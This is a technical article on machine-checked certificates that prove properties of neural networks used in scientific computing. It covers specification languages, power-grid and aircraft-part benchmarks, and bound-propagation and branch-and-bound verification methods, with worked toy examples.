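# Machine-checked certificates for neural networks in scientific computing

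## What a certificate is and where it fits in a scientific computation

A machine-checked certificate for a neural network is a finite piece of data that a small program can use to confirm that the network has a stated property on every input in a stated region. The property might be that a predicted temperature stays below a limit, or that a computed flow satisfies its equation to within a known error. Certificates are needed because neural networks now do work that simulators, equation solvers and control software used to do, and the usual evidence that a network works is its error on a set of test inputs, which covers only those inputs. A certificate covers the whole region, but it requires much more computation and depends on some assumptions that its user has to know about.

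### The network as a fixed function

A neural network has usually been trained before anyone tries to prove something about it, and by then it is a fixed formula that turns input numbers into output numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, treats the network as a weighted graph. Each node after the inputs multiplies each value it receives by the weight on that connection, adds the results, and applies a simple function of one variable, called the activation, to the sum. Most networks also add a constant at each node. Training is the search for good weights. Afterwards the weights are constants, and the formula can be inspected even if it has millions of terms.

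The two activations that matter most here are ReLU and tanh. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into flat-sided regions, and the network is a linear formula inside each one, so a proof can use linear arithmetic case by case. Tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and a proof about it has to enclose the curve between simpler functions. Networks that solve differential equations still usually need a smooth activation, because the equation contains derivatives of the network's output, and the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero wherever it exists.

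### What scientists use networks for

A surrogate is a network that imitates a computationally intensive simulation. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, discuss one for the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. It learned from runs of a conventional ice-flow model to predict glacier velocity from ice thickness and friction at the base. The surrogate saves computing time when a study has to run the model many times, for instance to estimate the glacier's effect on sea level under many plausible friction patterns. Learned models do similar work in weather forecasting, where ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

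Other networks, such as physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), represent the unknown solution of an equation directly. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the candidate fails to satisfy the equation at a point, along with any mismatch at the boundary and the starting time. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, used a PINN to look for a flow of an ideal fluid that becomes infinite in finite time. They converted the trained network into a spline, a patchwork of polynomials, and rigorously bounded the spline's residual at about 10⁻⁵ in a mean-square sense and about 10⁻³ at the worst point. They then replayed the numerical certificates in the proof assistant Lean, which checks mathematical proofs by machine. The proof that a true solution stays near this approximate one is still incomplete. The residual can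 go much lower in simpler problems. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) reports a residual of about 10⁻¹³ for one model equation, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, and gives this as the accuracy that computer-assisted proofs currently require.

A controller is a network that chooses actions. The oldest benchmark in network verification, ACAS Xu, is an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate a property that comes from engineering knowledge. The network takes five measurements, such as the distance and relative angle of an intruding aircraft, and returns one of five advisories. One of the nine properties its engineers wrote down is that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

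### What test points leave open

A network's output can vary between two test points in any way its formula allows. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1000 uniformly distributed random samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

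Berner and colleagues proved that the number of samples any learning method needs to guarantee a given accuracy at every input can grow exponentially with the number of input variables and the depth of the network, even if the method chooses each sample based on earlier ones. With 15 input variables, seven layers and modest weights, an accuracy of about one part in a thousand already requires more samples than there are atoms in the universe. Achieving a small average error requires only polynomially many samples.

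The theorem applies to a learner who sees an unknown function only through samples and knows little else about it. Someone who has the weights of a trained network can do better, because the weights give an explicit formula that covers every input. This helps less when the network is a surrogate, because the simulator it imitates is often too large to analyse and is known in practice only at the points where people ran it. In that case, analysing the network alone cannot bound its distance from the simulator. A proof about the surrogate has to refer to something explicit, such as a permitted range, a conservation law or the differential equation itself.

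A larger or better-designed test narrows the gap between the largest error found and the largest possible error, but does not close it. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, simulated 120 networks that run partly on optical hardware. They varied the hardware within its manufacturing tolerances rather than the inputs, but the same logic applies. For every network, a targeted search found a device within tolerance whose error was larger than that of any of 1000 random devices, and up to 3.1 times the largest error among the first 200. Such devices were rare. For each network, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of drawing one at random was at most 0.37%. Random testing therefore gives a fair estimate of how often large errors occur, but is a poor guide to how large they can get. Even the targeted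 search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a better search might find a larger one.

A proof gives an upper bound on the worst case. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) studies networks that choose operating points for power grids, and its proved limits on constraint violations were larger than any violation in the test sets. The true worst case lies between the two figures. The gap may exist because the tests missed inputs that cause larger violations, because the proved limit is looser than necessary, or both, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

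### Verifier, certificate and checker

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the verification task in its usual form. Let f be the network, X the set of admissible inputs and ψ the required property of the output. The claim to prove is that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. Together, X and ψ make up the specification. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false.

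If the verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in a trained highway-driving network, including one where braking could have avoided a crash. The car in front very rarely braked in the training simulator, so the network had little chance to learn what to do.

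If the verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the user has nothing to run to check that answer. The general-purpose logic solvers used in much software verification have the same problem, and Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that a wrong answer of this kind gives false assurance exactly where assurance matters. The user needs evidence for the answer that a machine can check.

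A toy network from Desmartin and colleagues makes this concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂).

Suppose that an output between 4 and 5 would be an error. Testing a million input pairs would suggest that this cannot happen, but a short argument proves it. The difference x₂ − x₁ is at most 1, so the first term is at most 2. The second term subtracts something that is never negative, so y is at most 2. (The true maximum is 1, but the looser bound is enough here.) These inequalities are in effect a certificate, and a reader can check them without knowing how anyone found them.

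Real networks need many more steps. When simple bounds do not settle the question, the verifier splits it into cases, such as whether the input to a given ReLU is positive or negative, and must refute every case. The general problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method avoids very long running times on the worst instances. The certificate can grow with the search. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that for Marabou, a widely used verifier, the number of splits, and therefore the proof size, could be exponential in the number of neurons.

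Desmartin and colleagues consider it close to infeasible to prove a mature verifier correct once and for all, because it is a large library with many optimisations. Proving parts of one correct is feasible. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal verification of the component of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input region, in isolation from the interchangeable routines that do the verifying and falsifying.

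The more common answer is to split the work between two programs. The verifier may be large, fast and untrusted, provided that it writes a certificate for each positive answer. A checker, usually a smaller and slower program, then confirms the certificate without repeating the search. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, so that the checker's arithmetic involves no rounding. Desmartin and colleagues say that a checker should be much simpler than the verifier and should be proved correct. With such a checker, an error in the verifier leads to a rejected certificate, so the user gets no answer rather than a false one.

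### An idea from operating systems

This arrangement is older than its use for neural networks. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating-system kernel to run untrusted programs safely. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) sets out the general method. The supplier finds the proof, which is the hard part, and the recipient validates it with a simple algorithm. The recipient can then run the program many times with no further checks. The recipient has to trust the validator and the soundness of the policy, but not the supplier. Tampering can't make the recipient run an unsafe program, because an altered program whose proof still passes is still safe.

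Necula's approach carries over directly to neural networks except in one respect. His proof was about the machine code that the recipient was about to run. Cordeiro and colleagues stress that a network verifier usually reads a translated description of the network, while a different program produces the answers that people use. A certificate for a network therefore also needs evidence that the description matches that program.

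### The chain of links

LeanDojo's *Why Verification Matters*, part of the documentation for a verification project in Lean, describes a guarantee as an implication from a checked artifact and named boundary assumptions to a claim about the model. In a scientific computation, the artifact and assumptions spread over seven links.

| Link | What breaks if it fails |
|---|---|
| Specification: the input region and the required property | The proof is valid but answers a question that nobody meant to ask. |
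| Mathematical model of the network: the formula and weights that the verifier reads | The theorem is true of some other network than the trained one. |
| Bounds: guaranteed ranges for the network's values | A range that is too narrow leaves out values that the network can produce. |
| Proof: the argument from the bounds to the property | A missing case leaves the property unproved even if every bound is right. |
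| Checker: the program that accepts or rejects the certificate | A false certificate can pass as a true one. |
| Running program: the code and hardware that produce the answers | The deployed computation differs from the function in the theorem. |
| Fit between equation and world | The network solves its equation correctly and still predicts the wrong thing. |

The checker guards only two of the other six links, the bounds and the proof, and faults do occur there. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to Marabou, and the checker could not confirm 77 of the individual cases, probably because of numerical instability in the verifier. Unless someone does separate work to secure them, the remaining links belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nothing in the process checks.

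The checker itself can be wrong. Philipp's project, which studied logic solvers rather than networks, found soundness defects in five solvers and three proof checkers, so a checker's small size doesn't guarantee that it is correct. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how the steps before and after the proof can leave a certificate attached to the wrong computation. Exporting a network to another file format can change what it computes, the two versions can use different padding conventions, and rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can break a guarantee proved for exact numbers.

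No proof about the network can establish the last link. Scientific computing has long distinguished verification, which asks whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which asks whether they are the correct equations. Certificates are a form of verification. In the glacier example, Jakeman and colleagues note that the training data came from a simplified model of ice flow, which modellers often choose over the more accurate Stokes equations because it requires less computation. A network certified to reproduce the simplified model perfectly would also reproduce its errors, and only measurements of the ice can show how large those errors are.

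## Writing down what the network must satisfy

Proving that a tool is reliable requires a specification of which inputs it should handle and what would count as a failure. Cordeiro and colleagues write the specification as a condition P, which defines the region of inputs, and a condition Q, which the output must then satisfy. For a power grid, P could be that each customer's demand is within 5% of the forecast, and Q that a certain generator's predicted output stays below 300 megawatts. Verifiers most commonly work with linear inequalities like these.

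VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, can only describe a search for an input, so the writer must negate the property by hand and describe a counterexample. The toy network from earlier computes y = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. To prove that y is at most 2, the writer lists the four input bounds and adds y > 2. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, so the property holds.

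### Properties that scientific tools allow

The easiest property to write is a range, such as a predicted concentration between 0 and 1 or a predicted temperature below a part's melting point. Physical constraints relate several numbers. If a network predicts the flows in three pipes that meet at a junction, the flow in should equal the flow out to within some tolerance, which can be written as a pair of linear inequalities. A limit on the residual of a differential equation is also such a constraint, but it involves derivatives of the network's output and needs separate methods.

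Engineers often know the direction of an effect but not its size. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with the others fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. The toy network is monotone in x₁ because raising x₁ shrinks the first term or leaves it at zero and increases the amount the second term subtracts, so y never rises. It is not monotone in x₂, because raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1 when x₁ = 0 but lowers y from −2 to −3 when x₁ = 1.

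A monotonicity claim compares two runs of the same network, but the first version of VNN-LIB allowed only one run per query. People worked around this by merging two copies into one larger network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged network is not the one deployed, and that the verifier cannot reuse bounds from one copy on the other. Their new version lets a query declare a second network as equal to the first.

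A plausible property can still be false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers, in which one benchmark consisted of 50 monotonicity claims about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Verifiers found a counterexample to every claim.

A controller needs a property that covers its behavior over time. At each step, the system's state x (its position, speed and so on) changes to a next state F(x), which depends on the physics and the controller's action. The engineer wants every starting state in some region to end up at a target, which a bound on one output of the network does not establish. A Lyapunov function reduces the problem to a single step. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step, so V(F(x))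 < V(x) for every x other than the target. Suppose the state is one number, the target is 0, and the controller halves the state at each step, so F(x) = x/2. Then V(x) = x² works, because V(F(x)) = x²/4. If V falls at every step from every state with V(x) < c, a system that starts in that set never leaves it.

The competition has a benchmark of this kind for a drone that moves in a plane, with both the controller and V trained. The regions to check are rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which exclude the target, where V cannot decrease further. The benchmark also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that the whole problem contains only ReLUs. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

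Safety is a weaker demand than stability, because the system only has to avoid unsafe states. Another benchmark, cersyve, uses a network to label states as safe. The benchmark requires a proof that every state labeled safe satisfies the safety limits and leads to another state labeled safe. The input region is the entire bounded state space, which is feasible partly because the systems have only two to six state variables.

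### A worked case: the power-flow benchmark

Grid operators must choose generator outputs and voltages that meet demand at the lowest cost without exceeding the grid's physical limits. This problem, AC optimal power flow, is slow to solve, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer. The benchmark ml4acopf, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, expresses the reliability of such a neural network as a claim that a verifier can prove or disprove.

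AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023) describes a small example grid with 5 generators, 11 loads, 20 lines and 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The input is 22 numbers, the active and reactive power that each load draws. (Active power does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth and affects voltage.) The first part of the network, built only from matrix multiplications and ReLUs, predicts a solution. The second part applies the grid's equations to that prediction and computes how far it violates each constraint. The whole network returns 186 numbers: 10 for the generators, 28 for the voltages, 80 for the power at the two ends of each line, 40 for violations of line limits and 28 for violations of power balance.

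The benchmark checks four constraints. Three of them are limits: the flow on a line must stay within its thermal rating, each generator must stay between its minimum and maximum output, and so must the voltage at each bus. The fourth is an equation. At every bus, generation minus demand must equal the power that leaves along the lines. For a simple line from bus i to bus j, the active power leaving bus i is

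p = g·vᵢ² − vᵢ·vⱼ·(g·cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + b·sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where v and θ are the size and angle of the voltage at each bus, and g and b are constants of the line. A network's prediction will almost never satisfy an equation exactly, so the property needs a tolerance. AI4OPT's example requires the active-power imbalance at each bus to be at most

max(0.001, 0.01 × demand at that bus),

with the same rule for reactive power. A bus with a demand of 0.5 may be off by 0.005, and a bus with no load by 0.001. The claim is that the worst imbalance, over all 14 buses and every demand in the region, stays within these tolerances.

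The second part is needed because VNN-LIB, the specification language, has no sine or cosine. Version 2.0 allows products but still lacks both functions. The benchmark therefore includes the equations in the network file. This works, but a reviewer might not look there for half of the specification. A wrong line constant or a flipped sign in that file would lead to a valid proof about a different grid.

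The input region starts from a demand profile for which a feasible solution exists. The loads then vary by a chosen percentage, with some added random noise. According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposers set the size of the variation and the permitted violation to values at which a simple attack, which repeatedly nudges the input towards a larger violation, did not easily succeed. This is reasonable for a contest, since an example that a quick attack can settle is a poor test of a prover. The best verifier in 2026 proved 62 of the 69 claims and refuted 6. Setting the variation and permitted violation this way would not be a good way to assure a real grid, because its operator has to base the region on the demand that the grid may face and the tolerance on what the equipment can withstand. The proposers also say that the variation does not exactly match physical laws.

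All four properties are about feasibility, so a network that always chose safe but wasteful settings would satisfy all of them. A feasible output can also be far from the right answer. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model of AC power*, measured the distance between a network's prediction and actual solutions of the power-flow equations on a 14-bus grid, and found inputs with errors as large as 3.4 per-unit in reactive power. (Per-unit values are multiples of a fixed reference quantity, often 100 megawatts for power.) Closeness to a solution is a different property from a small imbalance, and neither follows from the other without further argument.

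The specification can also be used in training. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* adds the worst-case violation to the training loss. On systems of 57 to 793 buses, the paper substantially reduces the worst violations and verifies all the operational constraints of large networks for the first time.

### The remaining life of an aircraft part

Unlike the power-flow benchmark, a benchmark from the aerospace company Collins has no equations that any correct answer must satisfy. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, which is how long the part will last before it needs repair or replacement. The input is a window of sensor readings over time, containing 400 to 800 numbers. Collins and Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, studied an estimator of this type for mechanical bearings in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. The estimator's output helps to plan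 maintenance on the ground.

No formula gives the true remaining life of a bearing from its vibrations, so Collins wrote down properties that any sensible estimate should have. The first is robustness, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. In symbols, for a recorded input x̂,

if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ,

where the bars measure distance and someone has to choose ε and δ. The benchmark changes between 2 and 16 of the readings, by 5% to 40%. Its monotonicity properties shift the input by 5% to 20% from a recorded point. For a bearing, the natural requirement is that stronger signs of wear never lengthen the estimate. The if-then properties have the form "if these inputs lie in these ranges, the estimated life lies in that range", and they do not depend on a recorded example. Several verifiers settled all 62 claims in 2026, finding 45 true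 and 17 false.

These properties are much weaker evidence than a bound on power imbalance. A network that returned "1,000 hours" for every input would be perfectly robust, and also monotone, since its output would never move in the wrong direction. It would fail only those if-then properties whose output range excluded 1,000 hours. The robustness region is also narrower than it appears from the percentages. Sixteen readings are at most 4% of the input, and the others stay exactly as recorded, so the proof doesn't cover noise that affects every reading.

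### When the only standard is data

For some tools, nobody can write an adequate Q. A protein-structure network takes a sequence of amino acids and predicts where the atoms go. The prediction is right if the protein takes that shape in nature, which people learn by measuring the protein in a laboratory. We have no usable formula that accepts the right structure and rejects the wrong ones for a protein that nobody has measured. Physicists do know the equations of the atmosphere, but a weather forecast is good if it matches the actual weather, and computer models have to approximate clouds and turbulence that are too small for their grids. A proof that a network reproduced such a model would therefore not prove that its forecast was right.

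P is also hard to write. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation, and that the common substitute is a small region around each training example. For a weather network, even a small box around a recorded state contains many physically impossible states, such as ones whose winds do not fit the pressures. A verifier could return one of these as a counterexample, and it would be unclear whether it mattered.

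Designers can still specify partial properties. Rainfall cannot be negative, the total mass of dry air should stay the same from one step to the next, and rotating a molecule should not change its predicted shape. Designers can often build such a property into the network, which makes the proof very short. A final ReLU on the rainfall output rules out negative values whatever the weights are, and a final rescaling can keep the total mass constant, up to rounding. In AlphaFold 2, the part that places the atoms had rotational symmetry built in. AlphaFold 3 dropped this and is trained on randomly rotated examples instead, which encourages the symmetry but does not guarantee it.

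A network can meet these requirements and still be far from correct. For example, a forecast can conserve mass exactly but put a storm over the wrong country. Formal work on weather and protein models also seems to be rare, and none of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition uses one.

### Verification and validation

People who build network verifiers use "verification" to mean proving any stated property. In scientific computing, it means checking only whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation is a separate task. This difference can make a certificate sound stronger than it is. Jakeman and colleagues apply scientific computing's older terms, verification and validation, to learned models. A proof about ml4acopf contributes to verification in both senses, because the property comes from the grid's equations. A robustness proof for the bearing network is verification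 only in the first sense, because there is no equation to solve.

When there is an equation, the total error splits into two parts:

|network − reality| ≤ |network − exact solution| + |exact solution − reality|.

A certificate can bound the first term on the right, but bounding the second requires measurements. In the power-flow case, the second term includes any difference between the line constants in the file and those of the actual lines, whose resistance changes with temperature. The split is not available for the bearing, so the direct test is to compare estimates with the actual lives of bearings that have worn out.

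### Mistakes that leave a valid proof of the wrong thing

A proof can cover too small an input region to be useful. Suppose that each of the 22 demands in the 14-bus example varies by up to 20% in operation, but the proof covers variations of only up to 1%. The proof then covers a twentieth of each demand's range, but only (1/20)²², or about 10⁻²⁹, of the volume of the operating region. This figure exaggerates the problem because real demands tend to rise and fall together. Still, the size of the region is the first thing to check when a network is described as "proved robust".

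A property can also be true for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. This is easy to cause by accident because VNN-LIB requires the writer to state the property's negation. To prove that the active-power imbalance is within tolerance at all 14 buses, the writer has to describe a violation at any of them. This takes 28 inequalities joined with "or", two for each bus, stating that the imbalance is above the upper limit or below the lower limit. If the writer joins them with "and" instead, the query requires an imbalance to be above its upper limit and below its lower limit at once. No network can do that, so the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable", and the user reads this as a proof. Swapping the lower and upper bounds of an input has the same effect, because the input region is then empty.

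Mistakes in a query are hard to spot by eye. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which one line of mathematics becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. They describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which the user writes the short version and a program can generate the VNN-LIB from it. An easy test for mistakes is to run the same query on an untrained network with random weights. If the verifier still proves the property, either the query is faulty or the property does not depend on what the network learned.

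Units cause the third common error. A program usually rescales physical quantities to convenient numbers before they enter the network, then converts the outputs back. For example, a network might receive temperature as (T − 290)/10, with T in kelvin, so that the range from 280 to 300 kelvin becomes −1 to 1 at the input. A writer who forgets the conversion and enters 280 to 300 has specified temperatures from 3,090 to 3,290 kelvin, and the verifier will check that range instead. The types in VNN-LIB 2.0 catch a mismatch in the format of the numbers or the shape of the data, but they do not include physical units. Tolerances carry the same risk. The figure of 0.001 in the power-balance rule means 100 kilowatts if the numbers are in per-unit with a reference of 100 megawatts, but one kilowatt if they are in megawatts. Putting the conversions into the network file, as ml4acopf does with the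 grid's equations, lets the writer state the bounds in physical units, but someone must then check the conversions too.

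## Computing guaranteed bounds on a network's output

To prove that an output stays below a limit, a verifier computes an upper bound on the output and checks that the bound is below the limit. A bound far above the true maximum is valid but useless, and a closer one takes more computing time. Verifiers therefore usually start with fast, loose methods and move to slower, tighter ones only if the claim is still unresolved.

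A network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₂ − x₁, f₁ = ReLU(z₁), f₂ = ReLU(z₂), y = f₁ + 2f₂.

(The earlier toy network has the same two hidden neurons but computes 2f₂ − f₁.) The claim that y stays below 3.5 is true, because the maximum of y is 3, but the simpler methods cannot prove it.

### Interval propagation

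Interval propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. A weighted sum is largest when every term with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every term with a negative weight is at its lower limit. In the example, this puts z₁ between 0 and 3, and z₂ between −1 and 1. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of each range puts f₁ between 0 and 3, and f₂ between 0 and 1. The output is then at most 3 + 2·1 = 5.

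The bound of 5 is valid but too loose. z₁ reaches 3 only when both inputs are 1, and z₂ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 0, so the two can't happen together. Intervals discard this kind of connection, and the bounds get looser from layer to layer. But the method needs only about as much computation as running the network twice.

### CROWN: straight lines instead of constants

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which encloses each neuron between two straight lines. The lines still depend on the neuron's input, so contributions from different neurons can cancel. CROWN first needs a range l ≤ z ≤ u for the input of each ReLU. There are three cases:

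- If u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z.
- If l < 0 < u, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

A neuron whose range crosses zero is called unstable, and only unstable neurons introduce error. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range [l, u]. It is furthest from the graph at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the line is at −lu/(u − l).

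CROWN works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron by its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes each z in terms of the layer before and repeats the step until only the inputs remain. In the example, f₁ equals z₁ because z₁ is never negative. The range of z₂ is from −1 to 1, so f₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2, and

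y ≤ z₁ + (z₂ + 1) = (2x₁ + x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) + 1 = x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 ≤ 4.

The −x₁ from z₂ has cancelled part of the 2x₁ from z₁, which does not happen with intervals. The last step is easy for any linear formula on a box, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range makes the formula larger. Here both are set to 1. At that point z₂ and f₂ are both 0, but the upper line gives 1/2 for f₂, which accounts for the whole difference between 4 and the true value of 3.

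In a deeper network, CROWN finds a range for each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers. Even so, Zhang and colleagues reported computing a bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, at a time when an exact solver could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. In TorchLean, George and colleagues define intervals and linear bounds as two ways to interpret the same network graph.

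### α-CROWN: choosing the slopes

The slope α of the lower line does not affect the bound on y, since f₂ has a positive coefficient there and needs only its upper line. It does matter for the earlier toy network, t = 2f₂ − f₁, if the claim is that t stays above −3.5. Using the lower line for f₂ gives

t ≥ 2α(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = −(2 + 2α)x₁ − (1 − 2α)x₂.

With α = 1, the lower bound is −4, and the claim remains unproven. With α = 1/2, the x₂ term disappears and the bound is −3, which is the true minimum.

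A real network has thousands of these slopes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues developed α-CROWN in *Fast and Complete* (2020), where the verifier calculates how the bound changes with each slope and adjusts all the slopes in small steps, much as training adjusts weights. In the toy network, the bound is −(2 + 2α) while α is between 1/2 and 1, so the steps lower α until it reaches 1/2. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time, and a poor search only makes the bound looser.

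The slopes also affect the ranges of the hidden neurons, and narrower ranges give better lines in every later layer. α-CROWN can therefore outperform a general linear-programming solver, which maximises a linear formula under linear constraints, when the solver must treat those ranges as fixed.

### Branch and bound

No choice of slope brings the bound on y below 4. Even a linear-programming solver that uses the upper line and both extreme lower lines, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, gets 4. The verifier has to split the problem, and the obvious place is the sign of z₂:

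- If z₂ ≥ 0, then f₂ = z₂, so y = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2(x₂ − x₁) = 3x₂ ≤ 3.
- If z₂ < 0, then f₂ = 0, so y = 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 3, which proves the claim. (A later section turns these two cases into a proof that a checker can confirm.)

On a larger network, branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and, if that does not settle the claim, picks an unstable neuron and makes one case for each sign. It bounds both cases, drops any it has proved, and splits the others. The search ends when no cases are left, the verifier finds a counterexample, or time runs out. If it stops early, the worst bound among the proved and remaining cases is still valid for the whole region.

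### β-CROWN: using the condition that defines a case

Within the case z₂ ≥ 0, plain CROWN replaces f₂ by z₂ but then takes its maximum or minimum over the whole box, including inputs for which z₂ is negative. This did no harm in the bound on y. In the toy network t, it does. There the case z₂ ≥ 0 gives t = x₂ − 4x₁, whose minimum over the box is −4, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. But z₂ is −1 at that point, so it does not belong to the case at all. (A verifier would not need to split here, given the right α, but the example is small enough to follow.)

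Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the missing condition through a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever z₂ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₂ can only lower t, so

t ≥ t − βz₂ = (1 − β)x₂ − (4 − β)x₁.

The verifier can now minimise the right-hand side over the whole box. Setting β = 0 gives −4 again, while β = 1 gives −3x₁, which is at least −3. For a case with z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, and the verifier adjusts β step by step to tighten it.

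The multipliers also make the method complete, meaning that given enough time it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Plain CROWN lacks this guarantee even after splitting every unstable neuron, as the −4 above suggests. It also can't detect when no input produces a given combination of signs. With multipliers, the lower bound for such an empty case can grow without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. Xu and colleagues had needed a separate linear-programming solver for this check.

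Bounds that are fast to compute can be more useful than tighter bounds that take longer. Wang and colleagues tested verifiers on 100 properties of an image classifier, with a limit of one hour each. A verifier that solved a linear program for every case averaged about 1,000 cases and 2,368 seconds per property, and ran out of time on 36% of them. β-CROWN, running on a graphics processor, averaged about 208,000 cases and 118 seconds, and ran out of time on 3%. With an older rule for choosing which neuron to split on, β-CROWN needed more than twice as many cases and nearly twice the time.

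### Why the number of cases can explode

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with k unstable neurons may need 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion when k is 30. Better bounds usually settle most cases long before all the unstable neurons have been split, but there is a theoretical reason to expect that no method will always avoid exponential growth.

Searching for a counterexample means determining whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on both its input and its output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a "yes" answer has a short justification that a computer can check quickly, and if every other problem with this feature can be rewritten as this one. Here the justification can be a list of which ReLUs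 are on. Fixing the list makes the network linear, so a linear-programming solver can quickly find out whether a suitable input exists. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, trying every list takes only polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

To see where the hardness comes from, take a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". No fast general method for these puzzles is known. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns a puzzle into a network with four ReLUs per clause. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and each part of a clause has a value p, equal to x for "A" and 1 − x for "not A". A clause with parts p₁, p₂ and p₃ then adds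 to the output

⅔·[ReLU(p₁ − ½) + ReLU(p₂ − ½) + ReLU(p₃ − ½)] − ReLU((p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 − ⅓).

If every input is 0 or 1, this equals 1/3 when at least one part is true and 0 when none is. Soltanalian proves that inputs in between never give a higher output than their rounded versions. With m clauses, the output can therefore reach m/3 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would thus also solve every such puzzle quickly.

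Soltanalian shows that, under a standard assumption, small random changes to all of these networks' weights do not remove the difficulty in the worst case. Random-looking weights therefore do not guarantee an easy problem, but the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to bound.

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) classifies the opposite question, whether a property holds for every input, as coNP-complete. A false property always has a short counterexample. If every true property also had a short certificate that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most researchers doubt. Some true properties therefore probably have only very long certificates, whichever verifier is used.

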